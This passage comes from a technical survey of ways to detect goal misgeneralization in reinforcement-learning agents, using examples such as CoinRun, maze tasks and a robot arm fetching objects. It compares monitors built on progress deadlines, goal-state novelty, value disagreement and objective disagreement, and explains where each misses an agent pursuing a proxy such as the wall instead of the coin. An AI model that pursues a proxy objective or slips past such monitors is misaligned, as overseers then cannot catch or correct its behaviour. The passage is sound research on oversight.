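| The arm jerks back and forth above the right object | Alarm | Alarm if it continues |
| The arm smoothly lifts the wrong object | No alarm | Alarm if the monitor can identify the requested object |
| The arm opens an unnecessary cupboard, then fetches the right object | No alarm | At most a delay |
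| The arm completes the task as intended | No alarm | No alarm |

A monitor could use a goal-conditioned agent's value function to measure progress. In the box-pushing task, a value of −40 at the start means the box should be at its target after about 40 steps. The monitor could raise an alarm if the box isn't there after 60 steps. Each combination of starting state and goal would have its own deadline, so the monitor wouldn't flag a long task as a failure just because other tasks are shorter.

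A monitor could also check whether the value estimate rises as the agent acts, but this would be less reliable because training can give the value network the same proxy as the policy. In CoinRun, where the value estimates were highest at the wall, they would tend to rise while the agent ran past the coin. The deadline still works in that case if the monitor can tell independently that the agent has not completed the task. In CoinRun it can, because touching the coin ends the level. But a robot that has put the wrong bag on a plate may stop moving as if it had finished, and something other than its own policy has to establish which bag it moved.

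The distance to the requested object is a more direct measure. In CoinRun, the distance to the coin falls as the agent approaches and grows once the agent has passed it. An alarm based on this distance would come within a few steps of the mistake, long before a deadline set by the length of the level. In the scene with a red and a blue object, a monitor could raise an alarm while the arm was still moving towards the wrong one, if the two objects lay in clearly different directions.

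To measure this distance, the monitor has to identify the object correctly. If it learned to find "the coin" from levels in which the coin was always beside the wall, it may have learned to find the wall. The measured distance then falls until the end of the level, and the monitor records good progress towards the proxy. A monitor with separate training data, in which coins appear in many places, would avoid this error, but it would need such data for every kind of object someone might request, and a similar definition of progress for goals that aren't objects.

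Progress checks are weakest when the agent completes the task but pursues something else on the way. The agents that hoarded keys still opened chests, and a robot that opens an unnecessary cupboard still brings the cup. If the detour takes only a few steps, a deadline loose enough to allow for ordinary variation will miss it. A tighter deadline would catch more detours but would also interrupt slow but correct attempts, and it would still give no warning before the detour began.

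## Signals over goal–state pairs

The request for a cup in the study combines a familiar goal with a familiar room, so only a detector that scores the two together can flag it. Such a detector estimates p(s,g), the joint distribution of states and goals in training, and flags a pair when −log p(s,g) exceeds a threshold.

### The part that neither marginal score contains

The joint score splits into three terms:

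−log p(s,g) = −log p(s) − log p(g) − log [ p(s,g) / (p(s) p(g)) ]

The first term measures state novelty and the second measures goal novelty. The third compares how often the state and goal occurred together with how often they would have if they were independent. It is zero if the two frequencies are equal, negative if the pair occurred more often than it would have under independence, and positive if it occurred less often. A detector that receives only the state or only the goal can't compute this term.

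In the two-scene example, suppose training had 100 episodes, 50 with "red" in scene A and 50 with "blue" in scene B. "Blue" in scene A has a count of zero, which would give it an infinite score. Add-one smoothing avoids this by adding one to the count of each of the four combinations. Each familiar pair then has probability 51/104 and each swapped pair 1/104. The scores, in bits, are:

| Pair | Scene alone | Command alone | Third term | Total |
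|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" in scene A | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.97 | 1.03 |
| "Blue" in scene A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.70 | 6.70 |

Any threshold between 1.03 and 6.70 separates the two pairs, and the score is available before the arm moves. But the score also depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 episodes instead of 100, the swapped pair would score about 10 bits, even if the robot were no more likely to fetch the wrong object.

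The average of log [p(s,g) / (p(s)p(g))] over the training data is the mutual information between state and goal, H(g) − H(g|s). Here it is one bit before smoothing, because the scene fully determines the command. The better the scene predicts the command, the less a policy needs the command and the more a swapped pair stands out. Pair novelty is therefore well suited to catching policies that ignore the command.

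The match is weaker when training contains a few exceptions. Suppose 2% of the training episodes had swapped pairs, all with the same score. A policy that ignores the command fails only in those episodes, so training may never correct it. But if the designer allows at most 1% of training pairs to raise an alarm, none of the swapped pairs can raise one, because a threshold that flagged one would flag them all.

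### Estimating densities when counting fails

Counting works when there are only four goal–state combinations. For continuous states and goals, a designer could join each state and goal into one vector and use kernel density estimation. Yang and colleagues call this kind of estimate "generally challenging" in high dimensions, so GOAT uses the spread of value networks' estimates instead.

A large state can also hide changes in the goal. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a maze task in which a four-legged robot's state has 111 numbers and the goal, a position, has two. If all 113 numbers count equally, changing the goal barely changes the distance between two pairs. The designer can give the goal more weight, but that weight then determines how unusual a new combination looks.

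Eysenbach and colleagues also trained a density model to predict where the agent would be later. It beat every other method on the maze task, where it had to predict only a position, but density models performed poorly with higher-dimensional goals such as images.

When the goals form a short list, the designer can avoid modelling the combination directly, because

−log p(s,g) = −log p(s) − log p(g|s)

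A network that predicts the command from the scene supplies the second term, p(g|s). For "blue" in scene A, this probability is 1/52, which gives a surprisal of 5.7 bits. The surprisal measures how unusual the command is for the scene and contains no information about how the policy will respond to it.

### Disagreement about how to reach a goal

Value disagreement sampling, Zhang and colleagues' method of choosing practice goals with an ensemble of value networks, has three steps:

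1. Draw a set of candidate goals at random.
2. For each candidate, compute the standard deviation of the networks' value estimates.
3. Pick a practice goal with a probability proportional to that standard deviation.

In most of the 18 robot and navigation tasks, agents that practised on these goals needed less experience than agents that chose goals in other ways.

Tarbouriech, Domingues and colleagues give the idea a theoretical basis in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (2022). For each goal g, their rule, AdaGoal, tracks D(g), an estimate of the number of steps from the starting state s₀ to the goal, and E(g), an upper bound on the error in that estimate. The agent practises the goal with the largest E(g) among those with D(g) ≤ L, where L is the farthest distance of interest. It stops when E(g) is below a chosen error threshold for all of those goals. The paper proves that, for problems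 with finitely many states, this method needs close to the fewest possible steps.

In the version for neural networks, the error becomes

E(g) = standard deviation over j of [ minₐ Q_j(s₀,a,g) ]

where Q_j is network j's estimate of the number of steps to the goal. After some simplifications, this gives exactly value disagreement sampling. Both methods score goals from a fixed starting state, so they become pair scores only if the current state s replaces s₀.

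Neither was built to raise alarms. Tarbouriech and colleagues ran a small test in a grid world of 52 squares, four of which lay in a second room that the agent could enter from the start with a probability of only 0.001. AdaGoal learned to avoid those four squares and concentrated on the farthest squares of the first room. An alarm would therefore need to use a high D(g) as well as a high E(g) to flag requests for the second room.

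The networks disagree about how many steps the agent needs, or how much reward it will earn. They might disagree about "blue" in scene A because they have no data on that pair. But they trained on the same episodes as the policy, so they can all learn to ignore the command as well. If they all predict a 90% chance of success in scene A whatever the command, the spread for "blue" is zero even though the arm fetches the red object.

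### Critics that compare futures

A contrastive critic estimates a ratio of densities without estimating either density. *C-Learning* (2020) introduced the approach for goal-reaching agents, with a classifier that distinguishes states the agent reached later from random states. Eysenbach and colleagues simplified it:

1. Take a state s and an action a from a recorded episode.
2. As a positive example, take the state the agent was in after a random delay, with long delays less likely than short ones.
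3. As a negative example, take a later state that followed some other, randomly chosen state and action.
4. Train a network f(s,a,g) to give high values to positive examples and low values to negative ones.

With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the best possible classifier gives the logarithm of the odds that an example is positive:

f*(s,a,g) = log [ p(g|s,a) / p(g) ]

Here p(g|s,a) is the density of later states after the agent takes action a in state s, and p(g) is the density of later states in general. If the agent is eight times as likely as usual to end up at g, f* is 3 bits. The method handles images better than a density model. It succeeded less than half the time on two image-based robot-arm tasks, but none of the methods in the main comparison made any progress on them.

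Without the action, this is the ratio in the third term of the decomposition, since p(s,g)/(p(s)p(g)) = p(g|s)/p(g), so a designer could use −f as a pair score. However, the critic matches states with places the agent later reached, whereas pair novelty matches states with the goals the agent trained on. The two sets of pairs are similar under hindsight relabelling, which turns places the agent reached into training goals.

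*ViSA* (2026) interprets the ratio as how reachable a state is, which is different from whether the agent obeys its command. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that their critic pools experience from all commanded goals. Suppose a robot in scene A gets both commands equally often and always fetches the wrong object. It ends up with each object half the time, just as an obedient robot does, so the critic's scores at the start of an episode are the same for both robots. The classifier in *C-Learning* estimates where the policy goes under the commanded goal, so it could tell these two robots apart. It would still rate a coin-seeking agent and a wall-seeking agent equally if its data came only from levels with the coin at the wall.

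More recent critics show what else a designer would have to check before adding a threshold:

- In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026), the best possible critic is log [p(g|s,a) / (p(g)C(g))], where C(g) depends only on the goal. The extra factor doesn't affect which action is best for a goal, but it shifts the alarm score. If C is 1 for "red" and 8 for "blue", every score for "blue" moves by 3 bits, so each goal would need its own threshold.
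- *Arrive and Survive* (2026) states the standard condition for the ratio to be well defined, which is that the negative examples must cover the goals that can occur as positives. For a goal outside both sets, the network's output means little, so a goal-novelty detector would have to screen requests first.
- *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) adds artificial goals to the critic's training data. This may improve the value estimates, but it could also make combinations that never occurred look familiar.

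### Rejecting targets that the agent can't reach

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, built a signal over goal–state pairs that does reject goals. Their agents plan by generating intermediate targets, some of which are impossible. In one test game, the agent has to collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster, and it can't put either down. Once it has the sword, it can no longer reach a target state without the sword, even though that target and its current state are both ordinary states of the game.

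The evaluator estimates D(s,g), the number of steps the policy will need to get from state s to target g. After each step to a new state s′, it moves the estimate towards 1 + D(s′,g). The value is zero once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends before it does, so the estimate for an impossible target keeps growing. Ordinary hindsight relabelling would supply only targets that the agent had reached, so Zhao and colleagues took half the training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the planner's proposals.

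In this game, about 3% of the planner's proposals did not match any real state, and about 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach. Over 20 training runs, the evaluator estimated distances to both kinds more accurately than the planner's built-in estimator. The agent chose impossible targets less often and did better on new levels.

The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that rejecting such targets also reduces goal misgeneralization, because the planner is then less likely to favour a bad target. This argument applies to planners that propose the wrong target, but in the coin thought experiment the target is right and the policy pursues something else. The agent can reach both the coin and the wall, so both would pass a reachability check.

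An evaluator tied to the agent's own policy could do better in principle. If the robot always fetches the red object in scene A, the correct D(s,g) for the goal "blue" is infinite because the policy never reaches the blue object. But the evaluator can learn this only from episodes in scene A where the goal is "blue", or by generalizing correctly from other scenes.

### Harmless combinations raise alarms too

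Many new goal–state pairs cause no failure. An agent that has learned to get from one place to a second, and from the second to a third, may manage the whole journey without having made it before, which researchers call stitching. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) shows that some pairs can remain absent from the data however much of it there is. If some recorded routes lead from place 2 to place 3 and others from 3 to 4, but none leads from 2 to 4, recording more of the same routes won't supply the missing pair.

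Ghugare and colleagues tested this in mazes where each data-collecting policy kept to its own region, and asked agents to travel between regions. Two methods that learn by imitating recorded actions did badly. Neither ten times as much data nor a deeper network helped one of them much. Training on extra pairs, made by joining routes that passed close to each other, improved success by a factor of up to 2.5. They also found that most of the supposedly new pairs in a popular set of maze tests were already in its training data, so a designer can't assume that a pair is new without checking.

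Other learning methods handle new combinations of familiar states and goals better. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, trained agents to carry boxes to target positions on a grid. In one set of tasks, every training episode began with some boxes already on their targets, but no test did. The starting arrangements and the goals were each familiar, and only their combination was new. Several methods performed only slightly worse in these tests. In another set, agents trained to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid had to move them between diagonally opposite quarters, and their performance fell quickly as the number of boxes rose.

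Larger value networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance, but a density score based on the training data would be the same for a small network that fails and a large one that succeeds. If requests for moves between different quarters were spread evenly, a third would be diagonal, and a detector that flagged every diagonal move would stop both networks equally often.

### The features decide which pairs are new

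In realistic tasks, almost every exact pair is new. Three boxes on a 4-by-4 grid have 560 possible arrangements, so there are 313,600 pairs of starting and target arrangements. Ten thousand training episodes could cover at most about 3% of them. With camera images, even two attempts at the same task in the same room produce different inputs.

A detector therefore has to group states by their features, and how it groups them can determine whether it raises an alarm. The table shows scores for the 100 episodes of the two-scene example under three descriptions of the state, again with add-one smoothing. The last row assumes 1,000 possible images and a test image that was not in the training data.

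| Description of the state | "Red" in scene A (bits) | "Blue" in scene A (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which scene it is | 1.03 | 6.70 |
| Which colours are present | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The exact image | 11.04 | 11.04 |

Both scenes contain a red and a blue object, so they are identical under the second description, and the swapped pair looks ordinary. Under the third, every pair looks equally unusual. Only the first description distinguishes the two pairs, and a designer would choose it only if they already suspected that the scene predicts the command.

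With the wrong features, a detector can even miss the error and trigger on correct behaviour. Suppose the red object was always on the left in training and the blue one on the right, and the detector scores the command together with the side the arm moves towards. If the objects then change places, an arm that goes left for "red" picks up the blue object but scores only 1.03 bits, while an arm that correctly goes right scores 6.70 bits and triggers the alarm.

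### A constant goal and a missing experiment

If the goal is always g₀, then p(g₀) = 1 and p(s,g₀) = p(s). Goal novelty and the third term of the decomposition are both zero, which leaves

−log p(s,g₀) = −log p(s)

When the goal is fixed, the novelty of a goal–state pair is the same as the novelty of the state. Critic scores are similar. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), the agent always collects data under a single goal. That goal's marginal density is constant, so the critic's score for it varies only with the state and action.

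This would apply to CoinRun if Langosco and colleagues' agents had received "coin" as a goal in every episode. Trinh and colleagues' tests of Deep SVDD therefore also count as tests of a pair detector built the same way, and Deep SVDD did about as well as asking for help at random. With several goals, a pair score could respond before the agent makes a mistake, but CoinRun with one goal can't test that advantage.

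Searches of research preprints found no experiment that tested a signal over goal–state pairs on a goal-conditioned agent that misgeneralizes. Brown and Young tried to predict agents' behaviour from training history, but the agents had no goal input to pair with a state.

The robot that Xing and colleagues trained with two bags would suit such an experiment, since each command came with only one camera view. Their results also suggest that pair novelty could raise false alarms. Adding a third object to the training data stopped the robot from going for the wrong bag, even though the swapped pairs were still missing.

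The same change in the two-scene example adds 50 episodes with "green" to each scene. A familiar pair such as "red" in scene A then scores 2.0 bits, and "blue" in scene A scores 7.7 bits, one bit more than before. So the alarm is slightly stronger after the change that made the real robot follow its commands. In the real experiment, a detector that flagged every swapped pair would, as before the change, have stopped all the trials after it, including the 75% that the robot completed.

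## Signals from disagreement about the objective

A new combination of goal and state gets a high pair-novelty score even if the combination doesn't affect what the agent should do. Objective disagreement is high only when the objectives that fit the training data require different behaviour, as "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" can once the coin is away from the wall.

### Training that fits two objectives

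*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines this ambiguity formally. Training has goal–environment ambiguity between two objectives, U and Ũ, if, under every condition the agent meets in training, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under some possible condition, every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly on U.

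"Coin" and "wall" meet both definitions. When the coin is beside the wall, the same route is quickest to both, but when the coin is on a high ledge halfway to the wall, the quickest route to the wall misses the coin.

Friedl and colleagues then prove a lemma. Suppose a training process may return any agent that acts optimally for U under all the training conditions. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the process may return an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof constructs such an agent:

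1. Take an agent that acts optimally for Ũ under every possible condition.
2. Under the training conditions, its policies are also optimal for U, because of the ambiguity.
3. The training process may therefore return it.
4. Under the condition where the objectives diverge, it still acts optimally for Ũ and so does very badly on U.

The lemma assumes that training doesn't favour any of the agents that are optimal in training. Real algorithms have inductive biases, which may favour the coin or the wall. The lemma therefore shows that the training data can't exclude the wrong agent, but not how likely that agent is. It also assumes exact optimality, so a single training level with the coin elsewhere would end the ambiguity as defined, even if it had almost no effect on what the agent learned. Finally, the lemma treats an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to each condition, whereas a real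 network has to detect any change from its observations.

The paper's main application is an AI system that answers questions, where the question is an input, much like a goal. Suppose an engineer trains a program to answer "Is this code correct?" and labels every training example correctly. The program may learn to report whether the code is correct, or whether the engineer would think so. The two answers differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The question is still familiar, so a goal-novelty detector that examined only the question would not flag it.

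### Measuring the disagreement

Ambiguity is a property of training as a whole, but a monitor needs a number for the present situation. Regret, the expected return that an agent gives up by not following the best policy, can supply one. Let F be the set of objectives that fit the training data. Objective disagreement is the largest regret, under one objective in F, from following the best policy for another:

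Disagreement(s,g) = max over U and Ũ in F of [ V_U(s,g; π_U) − V_U(s,g; π_Ũ) ]

Here π_U is the best policy for U, and V_U(s,g; π) is the return under U from following policy π, starting from state s with goal g.

Suppose that F contains only "coin" and "wall", each worth a reward of 10. For simplicity, suppose also that the level continues after the agent touches the coin, and that a coin-seeking policy then walks on to the wall. If a wall-seeking policy hits a coin in the middle of the level 30% of the time, it earns 3 on average under the coin objective. The coin-seeking policy earns 10, so the regret is 7. Under the wall objective, the coin-seeking policy loses nothing, so the disagreement is 7. With these invented numbers, four kinds of level compare as follows:

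| Level | How new it looks | Wall-seeking policy gets the coin | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background, coin at the wall | Not at all | 100% | 0 |
| New background, coin at the wall | Very | 100% | 0 |
| Usual background, coin in the open halfway along | Slightly | 30% | 7 |
| Usual background, coin in a tunnel that the agent must go through | Slightly | 100% | 0 |

A new background changes most of the image but not which actions are best under either objective. It might still make the trained agent perform worse, but that would be a capability failure, which this measure doesn't detect because it compares only the best possible policies for each objective.

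In the real game, touching the coin ends the level, so a coin-seeking policy would never reach the wall in the third row. Its regret under the wall objective would be 10, and the disagreement would also be 10.

The designer also has to fix a scale for the reward functions. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 doesn't change which policies are optimal, so the multiplied version also fits the data, but it makes the regret 1,000 times larger. One solution is to require that the best policy earn an average reward of 10 in training under every objective.

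If F contains the intended objective and the agent follows the best policy for some other objective in F, the agent's loss can't exceed the measured disagreement. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) uses the same argument for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. As long as some classifier is right on both the training data and the new data, a given classifier's error on the new data is at most its largest disagreement there with any other classifier that fits the training data.

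However, the disagreement in the third row is 7 even if the agent has learned to seek coins. The measure identifies situations in which a proxy would matter, whether or not this agent has one, so it can stop an agent that would have done the right thing. Unlike pair novelty, it would not flag a combination just for being new. If every objective in F rewards putting boxes on their targets, a diagonal move that never occurred in training produces no disagreement.

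### Why separately trained networks agree

A designer can't list every objective that fits, and an ensemble may not be a good substitute for that list, because networks that share their data and inductive bias may all learn the same proxy. This could be one reason the ensemble did poorly on moved coins.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested an ensemble of two networks on photographs of birds. In training, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land, so a classifier could use either the bird or the background. The test included all four combinations of bird and background. On its worst combination, the ensemble was right 34.8% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Using labelled test images to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, which suggests that neither network relied enough on the bird.

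A randomly chosen ensemble may rarely include an agent with a different objective. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of the capable agents strongly preferred the white gem. An ensemble of five drawn at random from the 512 would include that agent about 1% of the time.

Networks trained for different functions may disagree more, but not necessarily about the objective. PPO, the algorithm used for the CoinRun agents, trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value of each state. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When they calculated how much each part of the image affected the estimate,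 the end wall had at least as much effect as the coin.

The actor had a different proxy from the critic, since it kept moving right when the wall was permeable. A monitor comparing the two would detect no conflict as the agent ran past the coin, because moving right also brought the agent closer to the states the critic valued most. The conflict appeared only at the wall, and neither the actor nor the critic was tracking the coin.

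### Training networks to disagree

Lee and colleagues propose a method, DivDis, that trains networks to differ. It needs unlabelled examples from the new conditions, meaning inputs without the right answers. One of their illustrations is a classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand:

1. Build a network with two or more heads, which are separate output layers on top of shared features.
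2. Train every head to classify the training images correctly.
3. At the same time, train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled images.
4. Use a little extra information, such as a few labels, to choose a head.

For step 3, DivDis minimises the mutual information between the heads' predictions. Suppose the unlabelled images contain equal numbers of cows and camels, with half of each on grass and half on sand. If both heads classify by animal, one prediction determines the other, and the mutual information is one bit. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, the mutual information is zero. It would also be one bit if the heads always gave opposite answers, so a head can't lower it by reversing the other's answers. An extra term discourages heads from giving every unlabelled image the same label. On the bird photographs, DivDis with two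 heads scored 82.4% on its worst combination.

Pagliardini and colleagues train whole networks one after another in a method called D-BAT. The first network trains normally. The second also has to fit the training data, but it pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data:

Penalty = −log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to class 0, and so on. If both networks give class 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.20.

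They prove, for a simplified case, that this produces a second network that relies on a different cue. Colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, and the first network uses only colour. The proof assumes that the unlabelled data contain the combinations of colour and shape missing from training. Under that assumption, the best second network uses only shape.

In one experiment with D-BAT, each training image joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a 1 to a truck, and the test required the network to classify the vehicle. Ordinary training scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. D-BAT scored 73.3% with unlabelled images from the test conditions, but only 58.0% with unlabelled images that showed other objects in place of the cars and trucks.

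They also tested whether disagreement signals unfamiliar inputs. When ordinary ensembles trained on five kinds of object saw an image of something else, they often gave one of those five a probability above 0.9. Most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. This is encouraging for using disagreement as an alarm, but because the images showed unfamiliar objects, the test measured how well the ensembles detect novelty, not conflicting objectives.

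The difference matters because the second network can also learn a shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails to produce different features when it is easier for the network to learn to tell unlabelled images from training images. The second network can then give the usual answers on training images and different answers on images that look new. A monitor built from those two networks would be a state-novelty detector.

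Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that D-BAT and DivDis both depend heavily on how often the true cue and the proxy conflict in the unlabelled data. D-BAT works best when they always conflict, as they would if every unlabelled cow were on sand and every camel on grass. In that case, heads based on animal and on background would always give opposite answers, which DivDis penalises. DivDis works best when the cues conflict half the time. With the wrong mix, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. A designer who doesn't know the proxy has no direct way to tell which mix the data contain.

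Accuracy also depends on the network's architecture and pretraining. Replacing the best combination with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could adjust the unlabelled data so that one kind of network succeeded while another did no better than guessing, or the reverse.

### Two reward functions for CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, apply the same idea to an agent that misgeneralizes. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then used an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) as follows:

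1. The agent explored 50 test levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly to the right, recorded the first 50 steps of each level and received no rewards.
2. ACE compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two possible reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
3. A person looked at two images, each typical of a high score under one function, and chose the one with the coin. This choice supplied one bit of information.
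4. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on test levels, using the chosen function in place of real rewards.

They also tested a "prudent" agent, which skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two functions. Over 50,000 test levels, the results were:

| Agent | Information about the test levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | None | 55.50% |
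| Standard agent | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | Recordings without rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | Recordings without rewards, one human choice | 71.70% |

The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. This is good evidence that the second reward function made the agent seek coins. The increase in the success rate is harder to interpret, because the ACE agent was not compared with a standard agent that had the same extra practice on test levels. The ACE agent also missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the paper does not distinguish levels where it died from levels where it ignored the coin. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes independent checks more difficult, and some of the authors, including Armstrong, worked for the company that owns it.

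Armstrong and colleagues used the two functions to retrain the agent, but a monitor could also use them to raise an alarm, by comparing the reward the standard agent and the ACE agent each get under the coin function. With a reward of 10, the difference averages about 1.3 per level across all test levels. This probably underestimates the true regret, since a better coin-seeker would get more coins. The monitor would need the recordings in advance, so it could not have warned about the first level with a moved coin.

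### Caution without choosing a reward

An agent can also act cautiously without deciding which objective is right. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed a way to do this for misspecified rewards. They treat the designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as its definition. A candidate for the true reward gains probability if the behaviour that the designer's function produced in training scores well under it:

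P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

The vector w̃ holds the weights in the designer's reward function, and w holds the candidate's weights. P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, φ̃ describes the average behaviour in training (for example, how much time the robot spent on grass), and β reflects how reliable the designer is. Z(w) corrects for candidates that score almost any behaviour highly.

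In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, a robot trains on dirt and grass and later encounters lava. The weight its reward function gives lava could not have affected its behaviour in training, so the training evidence doesn't determine that weight. Suppose three equally probable reward functions score a square of lava at −10, 0 and +10, and the detour around it loses 2 points under all three. The lava's average score is 0, so a robot that maximises the average score walks through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan with the best worst-case score. The worst case is −10 for crossing the lava and −2 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

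Another of their tests resembles Maze II, in which colour and shape no longer went together. Two sensors identified the target correctly in training, so reward functions that relied on either one fitted the training data. In the test, one sensor classified some lava squares as the target, while the other classified them as grass. A robot that took the designer's reward function literally could walk into the lava, but the cautious robot went to the square that both sensors identified as the target.

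Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every score under one candidate objective can change which candidate is worst. If staying at the starting point scores zero under every candidate, the robot tends to abstain by staying there when no other plan is good under all of them. In a preliminary comparison, however, the robots did best when the reference was the average behaviour from training.

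With this method, the robot avoided lava in simple worlds where it could tell the types of ground apart. The method still worked when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square, but all the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into the familiar types. The cautious robot also avoids new things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which a worst-case planner would avoid just as it avoids lava.

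### Which objectives to include

CoinRun's program gives a reward for touching the coin, so the objective is certain if a monitor can calculate that reward from the coin's exact position in the game's code. A robot doing the same task would have only camera images, and a program trained to recognise rewarded images may have learned to recognise the wall instead of the coin. The uncertainty is then about what the monitor has learned to recognise, even though the designer's wishes are clear.

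A more serious difficulty is that too many objectives fit the training data. "Get the coin if the background is blue, and jump into the lava if it is purple" fits any training set with only blue backgrounds. If F contains every objective of this kind, almost any new situation can produce a large disagreement, and the measure is little more than a novelty test that takes a lot of compute.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple objectives. Pagliardini and colleagues describe D-BAT as a search among the few simplest explanations. Lee and colleagues reduce the number of candidates by treating two functions as the same if they give the same answers on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from more than two hypotheses. Two may be enough when a dataset contains two obvious cues, but the Maze II agents could follow the shape, the colour or the brightness in the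 red part of the image. A monitor with two hypotheses might therefore have missed the one a particular agent had learned.

A preference for simple objectives is a prior, and the result depends on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward or a reasonable approximation. The follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also requires a prior over the possible rewards. If a monitor assigns 1% probability to the coin objective and 99% to the wall objective, the expected regret of running to the wall in the third kind of level is only 0.07. The maximum regret is still 7, but the maximum ignores probability, so a far-fetched objective in the set counts as much as a plausible one.

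A monitor still does not need as good a prior as an agent that commits to a single objective. The agent goes wrong if its first choice is a proxy, but a monitor that uses the maximum can raise an alarm as long as the intended objective is in the set.

The intended objective can't be in the set if the monitor's features leave out the coin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if they had described the ground only by its RGB values, probably none of their reward functions would have represented the true one well. If Trinh and colleagues are right that their CoinRun agent's features omit the coin, a monitor using those features would have the same problem. ACE started from images and did produce a coin objective, but it also had recordings of levels where the coin had moved.

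Finally, the agent may pursue an objective that F excludes, as the agents that hoarded keys did. Lee and colleagues' set contains every function with an average training error of at most ε. A designer could similarly include any objective whose best policy comes within a tolerance ε of the highest training return. In the simplified keys-and-chests maze, with the real agents' discount, a tolerance of 1% would admit the objective of collecting all the keys first. But this habit lowered the return by well under 1% in the test too, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch it would probably also stop the agent for many trivial disagreements. An alarm for chasing the keys in the inventory would be more useful, because that habit lowers the return more, but the monitor's set would have to include an objective such as "reach every key on the screen".

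## Obtaining evidence that separates the objectives

An alarm in a distinguishing situation shows that training was consistent with more than one objective, but not which objective is right. To get the new evidence needed to decide, a designer can add distinguishing situations to training, where the reward favours one objective over the other, or let the agent ask for help when it meets such a situation after deployment.

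### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin was placed randomly during training. With random coins in just 2% of levels, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more random coins helped further. If these agents had the usual 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that 2% "prevents" goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues claimed only a great improvement. The original experiment didn't include proportions between zero and 2%.

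A single such level would in principle rule out the wall objective, but training may never correct a policy that loses reward only on very rare levels.

The evidence also has to separate the right objectives. In Maze I, Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese around within a region near the corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes with the cheese anywhere, but the location proxy persisted unless the region was quite large. One possible reason is that training with a small region gives evidence against "go to the corner" but not against "go to the corner, then look for cheese nearby".

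### Using regret to find the levels that matter

The designers of these experiments knew which object to move. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a way to find distinguishing levels without knowing the proxy. It uses regret, this time that of the current policy π on a level θ under the true reward:

G(π;θ) = max over π′ of V(π′;θ) − V(π;θ)

In one version of Maze I, reaching the cheese on step d earns a reward of 0.999^(d−1). If the cheese is 20 steps away, the best return is about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets 0, so its regret is about 0.98. If the cheese is in the corner, the same mouse's regret is 0.

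Ordinary training maximises the average return, so a rare level has little influence. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose highest regret on any level is as low as possible. An adversary, which is a program that selects levels, searches for levels on which the agent falls far short:

1. Draw new levels from the usual training distribution.
2. Run the agent on them and estimate its regret on each.
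3. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store.
4. Train the agent on levels from the store, update the estimates and repeat.

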